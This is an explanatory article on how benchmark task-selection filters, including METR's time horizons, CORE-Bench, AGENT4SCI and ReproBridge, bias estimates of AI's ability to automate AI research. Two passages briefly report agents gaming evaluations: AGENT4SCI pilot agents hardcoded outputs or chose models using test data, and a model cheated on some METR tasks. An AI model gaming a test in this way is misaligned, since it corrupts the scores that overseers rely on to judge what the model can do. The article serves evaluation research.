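# How the choice of tasks biases estimates of AI's ability to automate AI research

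## What these estimates measure and what a task-selection filter is

AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research and development with little or no human help. People want to measure it because AI that improves AI could speed up the whole field, and some developers have tied safety commitments to that speed. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Much of the evidence comes from testers who give an AI system a set of research tasks, count its successes, and generalize from the results to research as a whole. The quality of that inference depends on which tasks they chose.

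AI research involves several kinds of work. Suppose a team suspects that a language model would learn more if it saw its hardest training problems last. The team has to decide whether this question deserves attention ahead of a dozen others. It then has to design a fair comparison, such as two small models that differ only in the order of their training data, and write the code. Someone has to monitor the training runs, because machines fail and runs go wrong. At the end, the team must decide whether a half-point difference is noise and whether the result justifies a much larger run.

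Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to list the tasks that make up AI R&D in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their component tasks, which economists use to study automation. Its entries are too broad to describe work at an AI company, so Epoch AI drew up its own list of over sixty tasks in six categories. One category, "Run", covers watching training runs, keeping large hardware clusters working and keeping public services stable. The list is a first attempt, based on a literature review and brainstorming, and it describes research as humans now do it. Epoch AI concedes that future AI systems might make progress in completely different ways.

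### From tasks to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts. In HCAST, a suite of software tasks from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, each task has written instructions, some starting files and a program that returns a score between 0 and 1. In one task, which takes a person about an hour, the solver must write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. Testers let each AI system attempt each task several times, use a threshold to turn partial scores into pass or fail, and average the results.

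The average is a percentage, and percentages from different benchmarks aren't comparable because scoring 50% on a hard benchmark takes more ability than scoring 50% on an easy one. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a unit that can be compared across benchmarks. This unit, the time horizon, is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an AI system has a 50% success rate.

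The calculation begins with people. METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks against the clock, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. (The geometric mean averages the logarithms, so one very slow attempt does not dominate.) The original suite had 170 tasks, from multiple-choice questions that take seconds to engineering problems that take a working day or more. Each AI system then made about eight attempts at each task, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

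P(success) = σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, and *h* and β are numbers fitted for each AI system. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is one half. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. β sets how steeply this chance falls as tasks get longer.

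A hypothetical system with a two-hour horizon, for which each doubling of task length lowers the input to σ by 0.6, would have a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 35% chance of completing a four-hour task. Its chance would reach 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or shorter. Real systems are similar. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than horizons at 50%.

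The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system, so the estimate depends a good deal on which two-hour tasks are in the suite.

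The longest horizon in the 2025 paper was about 110 minutes, for OpenAI's o3. METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

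### Whose time, and which clock

METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon measures how long a task takes a human expert, so a week-long horizon does not mean that an AI system can work alone for a week. Agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete.

Computer runtime, a separate measure, is the time a machine needs to carry out an experiment once it has started. In the example of the two small models, a person might spend three hours on the code and ten minutes each morning watching the training, which might take four days. A rule that every experiment "must run in under an hour" would exclude this experiment from a test, although it needs less than half a day of human work. Speeding up a slow program, by contrast, can take a full day of human effort but only a few minutes of machine time for each trial.

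Human working time also depends on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues took five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and compared the people who maintained the code with outside contractors. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Across all five issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. METR's task lengths come mostly from people who, like the contractors, start without prior context. METR therefore likens a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project would get a good deal more done in that time.

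The lengths assigned to long tasks are uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which are eight hours or longer. Only 5 of those 31 had measured human times, and METR estimated the others. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of the average. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with those attempts included and got horizons 28 to 47% higher. Even accurate task lengths would leave open whether the tasks resemble research.

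### The mechanic and the cars that start

Suppose a garage measures how good its mechanic is by looking only at cars that start. Of every 100 cars that come in, 80 start and 20 don't. The mechanic repairs 72 of the 80 that start, or 90%, but only 8 of the 20 that don't. The success rate on all 100 cars is 80%, so the test overstates it by ten percentage points.

The terms used for AI tests also apply to the garage example. The target task population is all the tasks that a claim covers, such as every car that comes in or all the work that makes up AI research. A sampling frame is a list of that population from which a sample can be drawn, such as the garage's job book. A task-selection filter is a rule that decides which candidate tasks enter the test, here "the car must start". Selection bias is the result on the selected tasks minus the result on the target task population, here plus ten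 points. The bias could also be negative. If most of the towed cars had nothing worse than a flat battery, the same filter would understate the mechanic's ability.

When METR designed its tasks, it had no record of software work comparable to a garage's job book. This matters because the same system has a different time horizon on a different distribution of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) makes this explicit by formally defining a time horizon as the human time of tasks from a given distribution that a system solves with a given probability.

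When METR moved to the 228-task suite, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. A change of testing software and random variation between runs account for part of these shifts, but METR thinks it likely that the new tasks also came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It calls this a natural result of updating the pool without a rigid rule for selecting tasks.

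### Six filters and the reasons for them

Testers have practical reasons for their filters, and most of the reasons are good ones.

A task must first be reproducible. Its code has to run, and if the task builds on a published result, testers have to be able to reproduce that result. Otherwise, when an AI system fails, they can't tell whether the system is weak or the task is broken.

Test tasks are short and use little compute because they have to be run many times. METR makes six independent runs of every task for each model it evaluates, roughly a thousand runs in all. If each run included a month of training on a large cluster, one evaluation would take longer than the model stays on the market and cost far too much. Test designers therefore shrink the experiment. One task in RE-Bench, METR's suite of machine-learning research problems, involves finding the best settings for a model with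 a certain training budget, but allows only experiments with less than a fiftieth of that budget. Another uses the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Epoch AI compares tasks like these with the work of a researcher who coordinates five projects at once across a million lines of code.

A test with clean data gives every system the same data set, already gathered, repaired and put in a standard format, so differences in scores reflect the skill being tested. But in ordinary research, finding out that the data are faulty can be most of the job.

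Automatic scoring restricts a test to verifiable tasks, those whose success a program can check. The alternative is expert judgment, which is slow and expensive, and experts disagree. METR used expert judgment for the repository issues mentioned above, with maintainers grading each solution by hand as they would a colleague's. That was feasible for a handful of issues but would be very laborious for a thousand runs. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scoring constrains the form a solution can take, and so tends to make tasks less open-ended and less dependent on value judgments.

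Difficulty filters remove tasks that are too easy or too hard. Some benchmark designers discard tasks that current models can already do, because a task that every system passes cannot rank them. Kwa and colleagues name HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples of this practice, which METR avoided. A task that no person has solved may be impossible as written. METR checked that at least one human could complete every task, and dropped five of its 71 shortest tasks because more than one person had failed them.

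The filters also introduce other restrictions as a side effect. To fit a piece of work inside a time limit and let a program grade it, the designer usually has to separate it from the larger project, which removes most of the background knowledge that a working researcher relies on.

Task-selection filters can bias estimates of AI's ability in either direction. Selecting tasks with clean data and clear goals plausibly raises the estimate, while removing tasks that current models can solve lowers it. A task without background knowledge is harder for people as well as AI, which lengthens the human time that METR assigns to it. The question is whether the filters together make measured ability higher or lower than ability across all research work, and by how much.

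### Success, share and speed

People use "progress towards automated research" to mean three different quantities, and it is easy to mistake an estimate of one for an estimate of another.

Benchmarks and time horizons measure success on tasks. For example, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's figures showing that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running finished models).

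The share of work automated is the fraction of all research work that AI does. Epoch AI rates every task on its list from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. A 46% success rate does not mean that AI does 46% of the work, because researchers may not hand over a task at all if they have to check every answer, and a share counted in tasks will differ from one counted in hours. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks may not reflect automation in practice, and propose tracking measures such as how researchers divide their time and how much research spending goes to capital.

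The speed-up of research as a whole is how much AI accelerates AI progress. If coding takes half of a researcher's week and AI triples its speed, the week's work goes only 1.5 times as fast. Even instant, flawless coding would at most double the speed. The time saved speeds up a project only if human hours were limiting it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates three steps: more capable AI supplies more research labour, this labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. A shortage of computing power for experiments can reduce how much the extra labour adds to research effort.

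Two recent METR results both look like "about twice as fast" but measure very different things. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with Anthropic's newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. That is a 1.8-fold speed-up on a single job, making a training script run faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the pace of a whole company's progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its central estimate as roughly double the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3, and with AI probably responsible for most but not all of the increase. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also separates its measures into inputs (such as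 agent use), process, and outputs (such as experiments).

A task-selection filter directly affects only the success rate. It affects estimates of share or speed indirectly, when forecasters derive them from task success. For example, the *AI 2027* scenario extended the time-horizon trend to estimate when superhuman coders would arrive, and used that date to estimate when AI research would be automated.

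## What benchmark construction records show was left out

Benchmark builders usually publish an account of where their candidate tasks came from, which rules removed some of them, and how many remained. These accounts are the most direct evidence of what task selection leaves out. They vary a lot in detail, and few state how many tasks each rule removed.

### CORE-Bench and its ten rules

*CORE-Bench* tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a published result when given the paper's code and data. Its tasks are based on papers from CodeOcean, a website where researchers post "capsules", each holding a paper's code, data and software environment. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) started with 5,090 capsules and kept 90.

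The CORE-Bench team used ten rules to select CodeOcean capsules. A capsule had to belong to a publicly accessible paper in computer science, medicine or social science, use Python or R, and contain a README file explaining how to run the code. The paper's code had to finish in under 45 minutes on CodeOcean's hardware, start from a fairly simple command, label its results adequately and give nearly the same results every time. The capsule also had to be smaller than 10 GB, and the team had to be able to reproduce its results on a local machine. The 45-minute limit is separate from the two hours that some benchmark comparisons list for CORE-Bench, which is how long an agent may spend on one task.

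The field and programming language requirements account for most of the excluded capsules, since only 1,657 met both. Agents in the original test did much better on Python capsules than on R ones, so leaving out every other language may matter too. The remaining rules, and the team's attempt to include similar numbers from each field, reduced the 1,657 capsules to 90. The team kept 25 of 128 medical capsules but only 37 of 1,259 computer science capsules. Because the team was trying to balance the fields, this gap is a poor guide to how many computer science capsules broke a rule.

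CORE-Bench includes only capsules with stable results. It rejected one that gave a probability of 0.42 on its first run and 0.78 on its second. A researcher who got those two numbers would have to find out why they differ, and CORE-Bench has no task that requires this.

Siegel and colleagues chose CodeOcean because its capsules were known to be reproducible with little effort. This choice excluded some of the hard cases before the team applied any selection rule. For comparison, they looked at a 2022 challenge in which independent researchers tried to reproduce machine-learning papers. Only 18 of the 28 papers that came with code and data were completely reproducible.

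Siegel and colleagues write that many real papers would fail these rules, but that the rules made the tasks clearer and so made high accuracy achievable for the agents of the time. In other words, they expected the filter to raise scores. The best agent in 2024 still solved only 21% of tasks at the hardest level, but Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that agents have since come close to full marks on a corrected version.

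### Competitions, conference papers and science benchmarks

*MLE-bench* (2024) draws on Kaggle, a platform where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given data set. The benchmark's designers began with 5,673 completed competitions, reduced them to 586, and screened those by hand for relevance to modern machine-learning engineering. They kept 75 for the test and seven more for developing agents. Here too, much of the selection happened earlier, because a competition's organisers choose the question, gather the data and fix the metric before it opens.

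*ResearchGym* comes closer to actual research because it asks an agent to invent a method that beats a paper's baselines. The agent gets the paper's data, scoring code and baseline methods, but not the paper's own method. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) started with 1,387 papers that four major conferences had singled out in 2025. A language model extracted basic facts about each paper, which the team used to remove surveys, analyses and theory, papers without public code or data, and papers whose experiments needed more than 24 GB of GPU memory (an H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 GB). From the remaining 90, the team picked five by hand, looking for an objective score, a realistic running time and scope for algorithmic creativity. Every task runs on one GPU for up to 24 hours.

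These rules may not all bias scores in the same direction. The memory limit removes experiments that are awkward to run, which may help the agent. The team also required recent papers to make models less likely to know the answers from their training data, which should lower scores.

AGENT4SCI asks agents to improve on the best published model for a scientific problem such as carbon forecasting or RNA design. Half of its 20 benchmarks come from one track of the 2025 NeurIPS conference, and for that track Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, published the whole funnel:

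- They started with 497 papers and removed 290 because the subject was AI, machine learning or computer systems in general, which left 207 on scientific or technical subjects.
- An automated check against seven rules left 70. Only 43% of the 207 papers met the limit on training time, six hours on one H200 GPU. Only 53% met the requirement that the validation and test data come from similar distributions.
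- Two reviewers repeated the check by hand and cut the 70 to 40, mostly over the same two rules.
- A closer review of papers and code left 10. Nine of the 30 rejected at this stage were AI papers that the first step had missed, and nine more had tasks that were too narrow or peripheral. The rest included failed reproductions and missing training code.

Zhong and colleagues also repaired what they kept, which a count of what remained would not show. They wrote missing training pipelines for three benchmarks, set aside validation data for two, and sped up slow code. They had good reason to make repairs, because in a pilot on 12 tasks with the original code, agents severely gamed the evaluation on five, for example by hardcoding outputs or using the test data to choose a model.

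RE-Bench has no survival rate because METR wrote its seven tasks for the benchmark instead of selecting them from a pool, but its time limit still narrows the work it covers. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, and that the 32-hour human result is the best of four separate attempts. Nobody spent 32 hours on one problem, so the benchmark provides little evidence about work in which the fourth day builds on the first three.

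In PaperBench, agents reconstruct published research and are graded with expert rubrics. Garikaparthi and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks lists 24 GB of GPU memory and 12 hours for PaperBench, and 640 GB of GPU memory for RE-Bench. Two tests of AI research can therefore allow very different experiments, though each produces a single score.

The table shows the four counted funnels alongside a fifth from *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents can rerun the experiments in machine-learning papers.

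| Benchmark | Source pool | Main reasons for exclusion | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues | 5,090 CodeOcean capsules | Field, programming language, code slower than 45 minutes, unstable results | 90 |
| *MLE-bench* | 5,673 Kaggle competitions | Little relevance to modern machine-learning engineering (586 screened by hand) | 75, plus 7 for development |
| ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues | 1,387 conference papers | Theory and surveys, no public code or data, over 24 GB of GPU memory | 5 |
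| AGENT4SCI (NeurIPS 2025 part), Zhong and colleagues | 497 conference papers | Off the subject (290), long training, test data unlike validation data | 10 |
| ReproBridge, Wang, Meng and colleagues | 742 conference papers | No code or purely theoretical (501), not drawn at random (191), missing materials, compute or closed models (14) | 36 |

### ReproBridge step by step

ReproBridge is the only one of the five benchmarks built from randomly chosen papers, so it helps show what random sampling does and doesn't achieve.

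The pool was the 742 papers that ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, marked as spotlights in 2026. This narrow selection of research already excluded experiments abandoned early and work that companies kept private.

A mechanical filter then removed 501 papers, about two thirds of the pool, because they were purely theoretical or had no code. Theoretical papers lie outside the question because they have no experiments to rerun. But a researcher might need to reproduce a paper that has experiments and no code, and that is probably harder than reproducing one with code.

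The team drew 50 of the remaining 241 papers at random, so the choice of which 191 to leave out did not favour easy papers or hard ones. The 50 are a fair sample of the 241, but they do not represent the 742, still less machine-learning research in general.

The team then dropped 14 of the 50. Six lacked code or other necessary materials, which the mechanical filter had not caught. Four needed too much computing power, because more than half of their main experiments each took over 100 H100-hours or more than one eight-H100 machine. The last four depended on closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service.

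In the inventory of dropped papers, at least three of the four that failed mainly on computing power are about training or aligning language models. One is about training large language models accurately with low-precision numbers. Some papers on language-model training remained, but the compute rule affects this kind of work most, and a claim about automating research at an AI company is largely a claim about such work.

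The 14 losses are 28% of a random sample, so about 28% of all 241 papers, including those nobody opened, would probably fail these rules too. The margin of error runs from roughly 17% to 42%. No such estimate is possible for the 501 papers removed before the draw, since none of them could have been chosen.

The 36 remaining papers yielded 1,463 tasks, each based on one number from a main results table. The team had five people try to reproduce each number on separate servers, with optional help from coding agents, and kept the 1,029 tasks on which their results agreed with the published number. Of the 434 tasks it dropped, 183 ran but gave incompatible numbers, 186 failed because of missing files, broken dependencies or faulty code, and 65 ran into limits on computing power or access.

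ReproBridge cut its pool from 742 papers to 36. Of the 706 papers left out, 191 were excluded by random draw, so the 95% reduction overstates how many papers were rejected. Wang, Meng and colleagues warn that their ReproBridge results are not a reproduction rate for the whole conference.

### Two wider audits

These five benchmarks are a small sample and might be unusual. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to study construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Its 29 expert reviewers recorded how each benchmark obtained its tasks.

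Designers wrote at least some of the tasks by hand in 43.3% of the benchmarks and reused data from an existing benchmark in 42.6%. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 7.0% relied entirely on random sampling, and 17.1% used it at least in part. Convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data set is easy to get, was the only method in 12.3%. Either 27% or 39% used it at least in part, because Bean and colleagues describe the same figure differently in two places.

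Convenience sampling can bias a benchmark by leaving out what is hard for models. Some benchmarks borrow questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, and whose questions therefore use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Language models do worse with large numbers, so a good score on AIME questions does not predict how well a model would do on the same problems with larger ones.

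Most of these 445 benchmarks are unrelated to research, and the review stops at 2024. It also counts a sample as random if the designers drew it at random from a task space they had defined, and ReproBridge shows how much can be left out when that space is defined. So even 17.1% may overstate the share of benchmarks that represent what they are meant to measure.

The other audit, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026), compares benchmarks for AI agents with jobs. It covers 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks, and uses a language model to match a sample of the tasks to the occupations and skills in O\*NET, the American jobs database. Two human annotators checked 90 of the matches, and agreement was about 90%.

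The benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of American employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the tasks, although 88% of management work is digital, and law accounts for 0.3%, although 70% of legal work is digital. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this to "methodological convenience", because designers prefer work that is easy to describe in a prompt and easy to check.

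The gaps in the fields covered matter less for AI research, which belongs to the field that benchmarks cover best. Testing whether a system can train a model doesn't require legal tasks. The figures on skills are more relevant. O\*NET sorts work into 41 skills at the level used here, and the coverage figures imply that CORE-Bench touches two of them and MLE-bench eight. A research job presumably needs more than eight, including some that involve other people, though O\*NET is a coarse measure of research work and Epoch AI's list of research tasks would be a closer match. If designers avoid management because its results are hard to check, they have the same reason to avoid tasks such as choosing a research direction or deciding when to give up on one.

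### Why a rejection rate is not a bias

AGENT4SCI rejected 98% of candidate papers, but how unrepresentative that makes it depends on the tasks it is used to represent. Of the 487 rejected papers, 299 were about AI in general. The first filter removed them because the designers wanted science. Their absence cannot bias a claim about machine learning for science, but it does matter if someone uses AGENT4SCI as evidence about AI research, because those papers are the subject of that claim.

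Heavier filtering doesn't reliably go with higher scores either. ResearchGym kept 0.4% of its pool, and an agent based on GPT-5 beat the baselines in just one of 15 runs. AGENT4SCI kept 2% of its NeurIPS pool, and at least one agent beat the published best on every benchmark in the suite. The agents and tasks were different, so this comparison can't show which filter is more biased.

Excluding tasks biases an estimate only if exclusion is related to whether AI succeeds. If a system would do equally well on the kept and rejected tasks, a designer could discard 99% of the tasks and still get the right answer on average. Construction records give the number of rejected tasks and often the reason for rejection, but they seldom include AI attempts at those tasks.

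When a benchmark rejects only a small share of tasks, the counts can put limits on the bias. With the original code, Opus 5, the strongest agent that Wang, Meng and colleagues tested, succeeded on 89.2% of the 1,029 tasks that ReproBridge kept. If it had also attempted the other 434, its success rate on all 1,463 would have been between 63% (if it failed every added task) and 92% (if it succeeded on every one). So this last filter could have overstated the agent's success by at most 26 percentage points or understated it by at most three. The same calculation is useless for a benchmark that keeps 2% of its pool, because success on the whole pool could be almost anything from 0 to 100%.

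The reasons for exclusion suggest that the bias is probably upward, and perhaps not far from the 26-point limit. People using coding agents could not get 186 of the rejected tasks to run, so an agent working alone would probably fail most of them. On another 183, careful attempts did not reproduce the published number, and an agent would usually fall short of it as well.

People also failed on the excluded tasks, partly because of problems with the papers themselves. Adding these tasks back would lower the agent's success rate without showing that a human researcher would have done better. An estimate of how much of the work AI can finish should include them, but leaving them out may make little difference to a comparison between AI and people.

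## When a filter biases an estimate, and in which direction

A short formula gives the size and direction of the bias that a filter causes.

Suppose someone draws one task at random from the target task population. Let *S* be 1 if the task passes the filter and 0 if it doesn't, and let *Y* be 1 if the AI system succeeds at it and 0 if it fails. The true success rate is E[*Y*], the average of *Y* over the whole population. A test gives only the average among tasks that pass, E[*Y* | *S* = 1]. To get that average, take the share of all tasks that both pass the filter and end in success, E[*SY*], and divide it by the share that pass, P(*S* = 1). Subtracting the true rate leaves the selection bias:

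E[*Y* | *S* = 1] − E[*Y*] = (E[*SY*] − P(*S* = 1) · E[*Y*]) / P(*S* = 1) = Cov(*S*, *Y*) / P(*S* = 1)

The covariance Cov(*S*, *Y*) is positive if AI succeeds more often on the tasks that pass than on the rest, negative if it succeeds less often, and zero if it succeeds equally often on both. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any filter. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, applies it to surveys, where *S* records whether a person answered.

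### A hundred tasks

Suppose a population of 100 tasks contains 40 tidy tasks and 60 messy ones. An AI system succeeds on 80% of the tidy tasks and 30% of the messy ones. It completes 32 tidy tasks and 18 messy ones, so its true success rate is 50%.

A filter that passes half of the tidy tasks but only 5% of the messy ones leaves 20 tidy tasks and 3 messy ones. If the filter selects only on tidiness, the system should succeed on about 16.9 of these 23 tasks, a score of 73%. The formula gives the same result. The covariance is 0.169 − 0.23 × 0.50 = 0.054, and dividing by 0.23 gives a bias of 23.5 percentage points.

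The test is accurate for each kind of task, but its overall estimate is wrong because tidy tasks make up 87% of the test and 40% of the work. Weighting the two results by each kind's share of the work would correct the error, under conditions that a later section sets out.

A much stricter filter can leave the estimate unbiased. If it keeps one task in ten of each kind, 4 tidy tasks and 6 messy ones remain, and the expected score stays at 50%. With only ten tasks, a single score could easily be off by 15 points by chance, but it would be too low about as often as too high. A lenient filter that drops half of the messy tasks and no tidy ones keeps 70 of the 100 tasks but raises the expected score to 59%.

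Strictness matters once passing is related to success. Meng rewrites the bias as a product of three terms:

bias = ρ · σ · √((1 − *f*) / *f*)

Here *f* is the share of tasks that pass, ρ is the correlation between passing and success, and σ is the standard deviation of *Y*, which is 0.5 for a system that succeeds half the time. The square root equals 1 when half the tasks pass and 7 when 2% pass, as with AGENT4SCI's conference papers. At that 2% pass rate, a correlation of only 0.02 would bias the system's score by seven percentage points.

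Collecting more data through the same filter doesn't remove the bias. Meng estimates that in the 2016 US presidential election, the correlation between intending to vote for Donald Trump and saying so in a large survey was about −0.005. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. A benchmark designer who adds tasks under the same rules likewise gets narrower error bars around a biased estimate.

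### Why automatic scoring favours AI

AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind the high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best on tasks that a program can score, and automatic benchmarks need such tasks too. Developers can therefore train models on tasks like those in the test, which makes the covariance positive even if the test's designers never looked at which tasks AI does well.

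Wei states the training half of this argument as a rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Keeping test tasks secret doesn't fully solve the problem. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that secret test tasks may still closely resemble training tasks, and that leading evaluation platforms such as Harbor are also used for training.

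Thomas Kwa, a main author of the time-horizon paper, accepts the argument in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January note from METR (2026). He says that writing automatically scored tasks that don't overstate real-world performance at all would essentially require METR to build more realistic training settings than the AI companies do, which is hard. Later evidence fits this account. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, but are significantly weaker on other work.

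Automatic scoring can also inflate a result without any selection of tasks, if a system tricks the scoring program. The covariance formula does not cover this error, because it treats every recorded success as real. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks, was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. Leaving out runs to get the 71-hour figure is itself a filter, and the model may well have cheated most where an honest attempt was likely to fail.

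### What pushes scores down

Choosing tasks that current models fail has the opposite effect. In an extreme case, a designer tries today's best model on 100 tasks and keeps only the 50 that it fails. The model scores 0% on the test, although it can do half of the original tasks. Suppose a later model can do everything the first model could, plus 20 of the 50 tasks in the test. It scores 40%, although it can do 70% of the original tasks. The test understates both models' ability, and it shows a gain of 40 percentage points when the real gain was 20.

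METR doesn't discard tasks because a model has solved them, but its choice of tasks may cause a milder version of the same problem. Like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. METR tries to make these tasks equally fair to people and models, but Kwa acknowledges in the METR note that selection bias is still possible.

A time horizon removes part of this bias because it accounts for task length. If METR picks longer tasks that are no harder for AI than other tasks of that length, the estimated horizon should stay the same. It falls only if the tasks METR picks tend to be unusually hard for AI given how long they take people.

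The need to run hundreds of attempts cheaply can also lower scores. An agent may fail a task it could otherwise do because it hits a rate limit or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Kapoor and colleagues note that people can clear such obstacles in a handful of trials but not across hundreds of tasks. Budgets also have to be small. In their trial, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store for about $1,000, and an Anthropic experiment in which agents wrote a compiler cost about $20,000.

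It can be hard to tell from a filter's description which way it will bias an estimate. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) started with 1,229 software tasks from two existing benchmarks. It kept tasks whose written description contained every type of information on a checklist, such as the desired behaviour and the steps that reproduce a bug, and 381 remained after a quality check. DeepSeek V4 Pro, given the original descriptions, solved 53.9% of these tasks and 63.0% of the 848 excluded ones, although complete descriptions might be expected to make tasks easier. Its success rate on the whole pool was therefore about 60%, so the filter lowered its score by about six points.

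The checklist explains part of this result. It required five types of information for a bug fix but only three for a new feature, so 49% of the feature requests passed and only 23% of the bug fixes. Feature requests were harder for every model Kim and colleagues tested. If the excluded tasks of each type were as hard as the kept ones, this change in the mix would account for about two of the six points. The kept tasks also required larger code changes, 134 lines on average against 94.

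This comparison covers software repair, not research, and it tests one model and only the last of several filters, since the tasks in the two source benchmarks had already been filtered. For AI research as a whole, the upward biases are probably stronger than the downward ones. The downward bias from choosing tasks that earlier models found difficult fades as models improve, whereas developers can keep training on any task that a program can score. Automatic scoring also excludes important parts of research, such as choosing the question.

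### Level and trend

A test can measure AI's rate of progress correctly even if its estimate of the level of ability is wrong. Suppose the time horizon on messy work is always eight times shorter than on tidy work. Both horizons then grow at the same percentage rate. In the logistic formula for time horizons, dividing the horizon *h* by eight has the same effect as multiplying the task length *t* by eight, so a messy one-hour task is as hard for AI as a tidy eight-hour task.

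Suppose also that both horizons double every 3.6 months. An eightfold gap is three doublings, so the horizon on messy work will take about 11 months to reach today's horizon on tidy work. On a logarithmic chart, the two trends are parallel lines, so someone who tests only tidy work will measure the slope correctly but expect every milestone on messy work about 11 months too soon.

The lag is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the gap, so the same gap produces a shorter lag when AI improves faster. The 3.6-month doubling time is an assumption for this example. According to Metavert, METR's own estimate for models since 2023 is 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158, which would make the lag 10 to 16 months. With the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper, the lag would be 21 months.

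Requiring reliability adds to the lag. METR (2026), a note on modelling assumptions, gives the horizon at 80% success as *h* · (1/4)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon, so the ratio between the two is fixed for a given β. If the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon, and messy work shortens the horizon eightfold, the combined gap is fortyfold. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach a given horizon on messy work at 80% success about 19 months after the headline horizon reached that length.

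The gap between scores on tidy and messy tasks can shrink even if AI remains just as many months behind on messy work. If each doubling of task length lowers the input to the logistic function by 0.6, an eightfold handicap in task length lowers a 50% success rate to 14%, but a 98% success rate only to 89%. The gap therefore shrinks from 36 percentage points to 9.

Time horizons can differ between kinds of task by far more than eightfold. In the METR note, Kwa reports that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a graphical interface, are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks. In the other direction, Epoch AI cites a rough calculation by Tamay Besiroglu in which computers of the early 1990s would have had a time horizon of hours or days if it were based on chess. METR nevertheless found similar exponential trends across several domains. Both Kwa and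 Epoch AI put more weight on the doubling time than on any one model's horizon.

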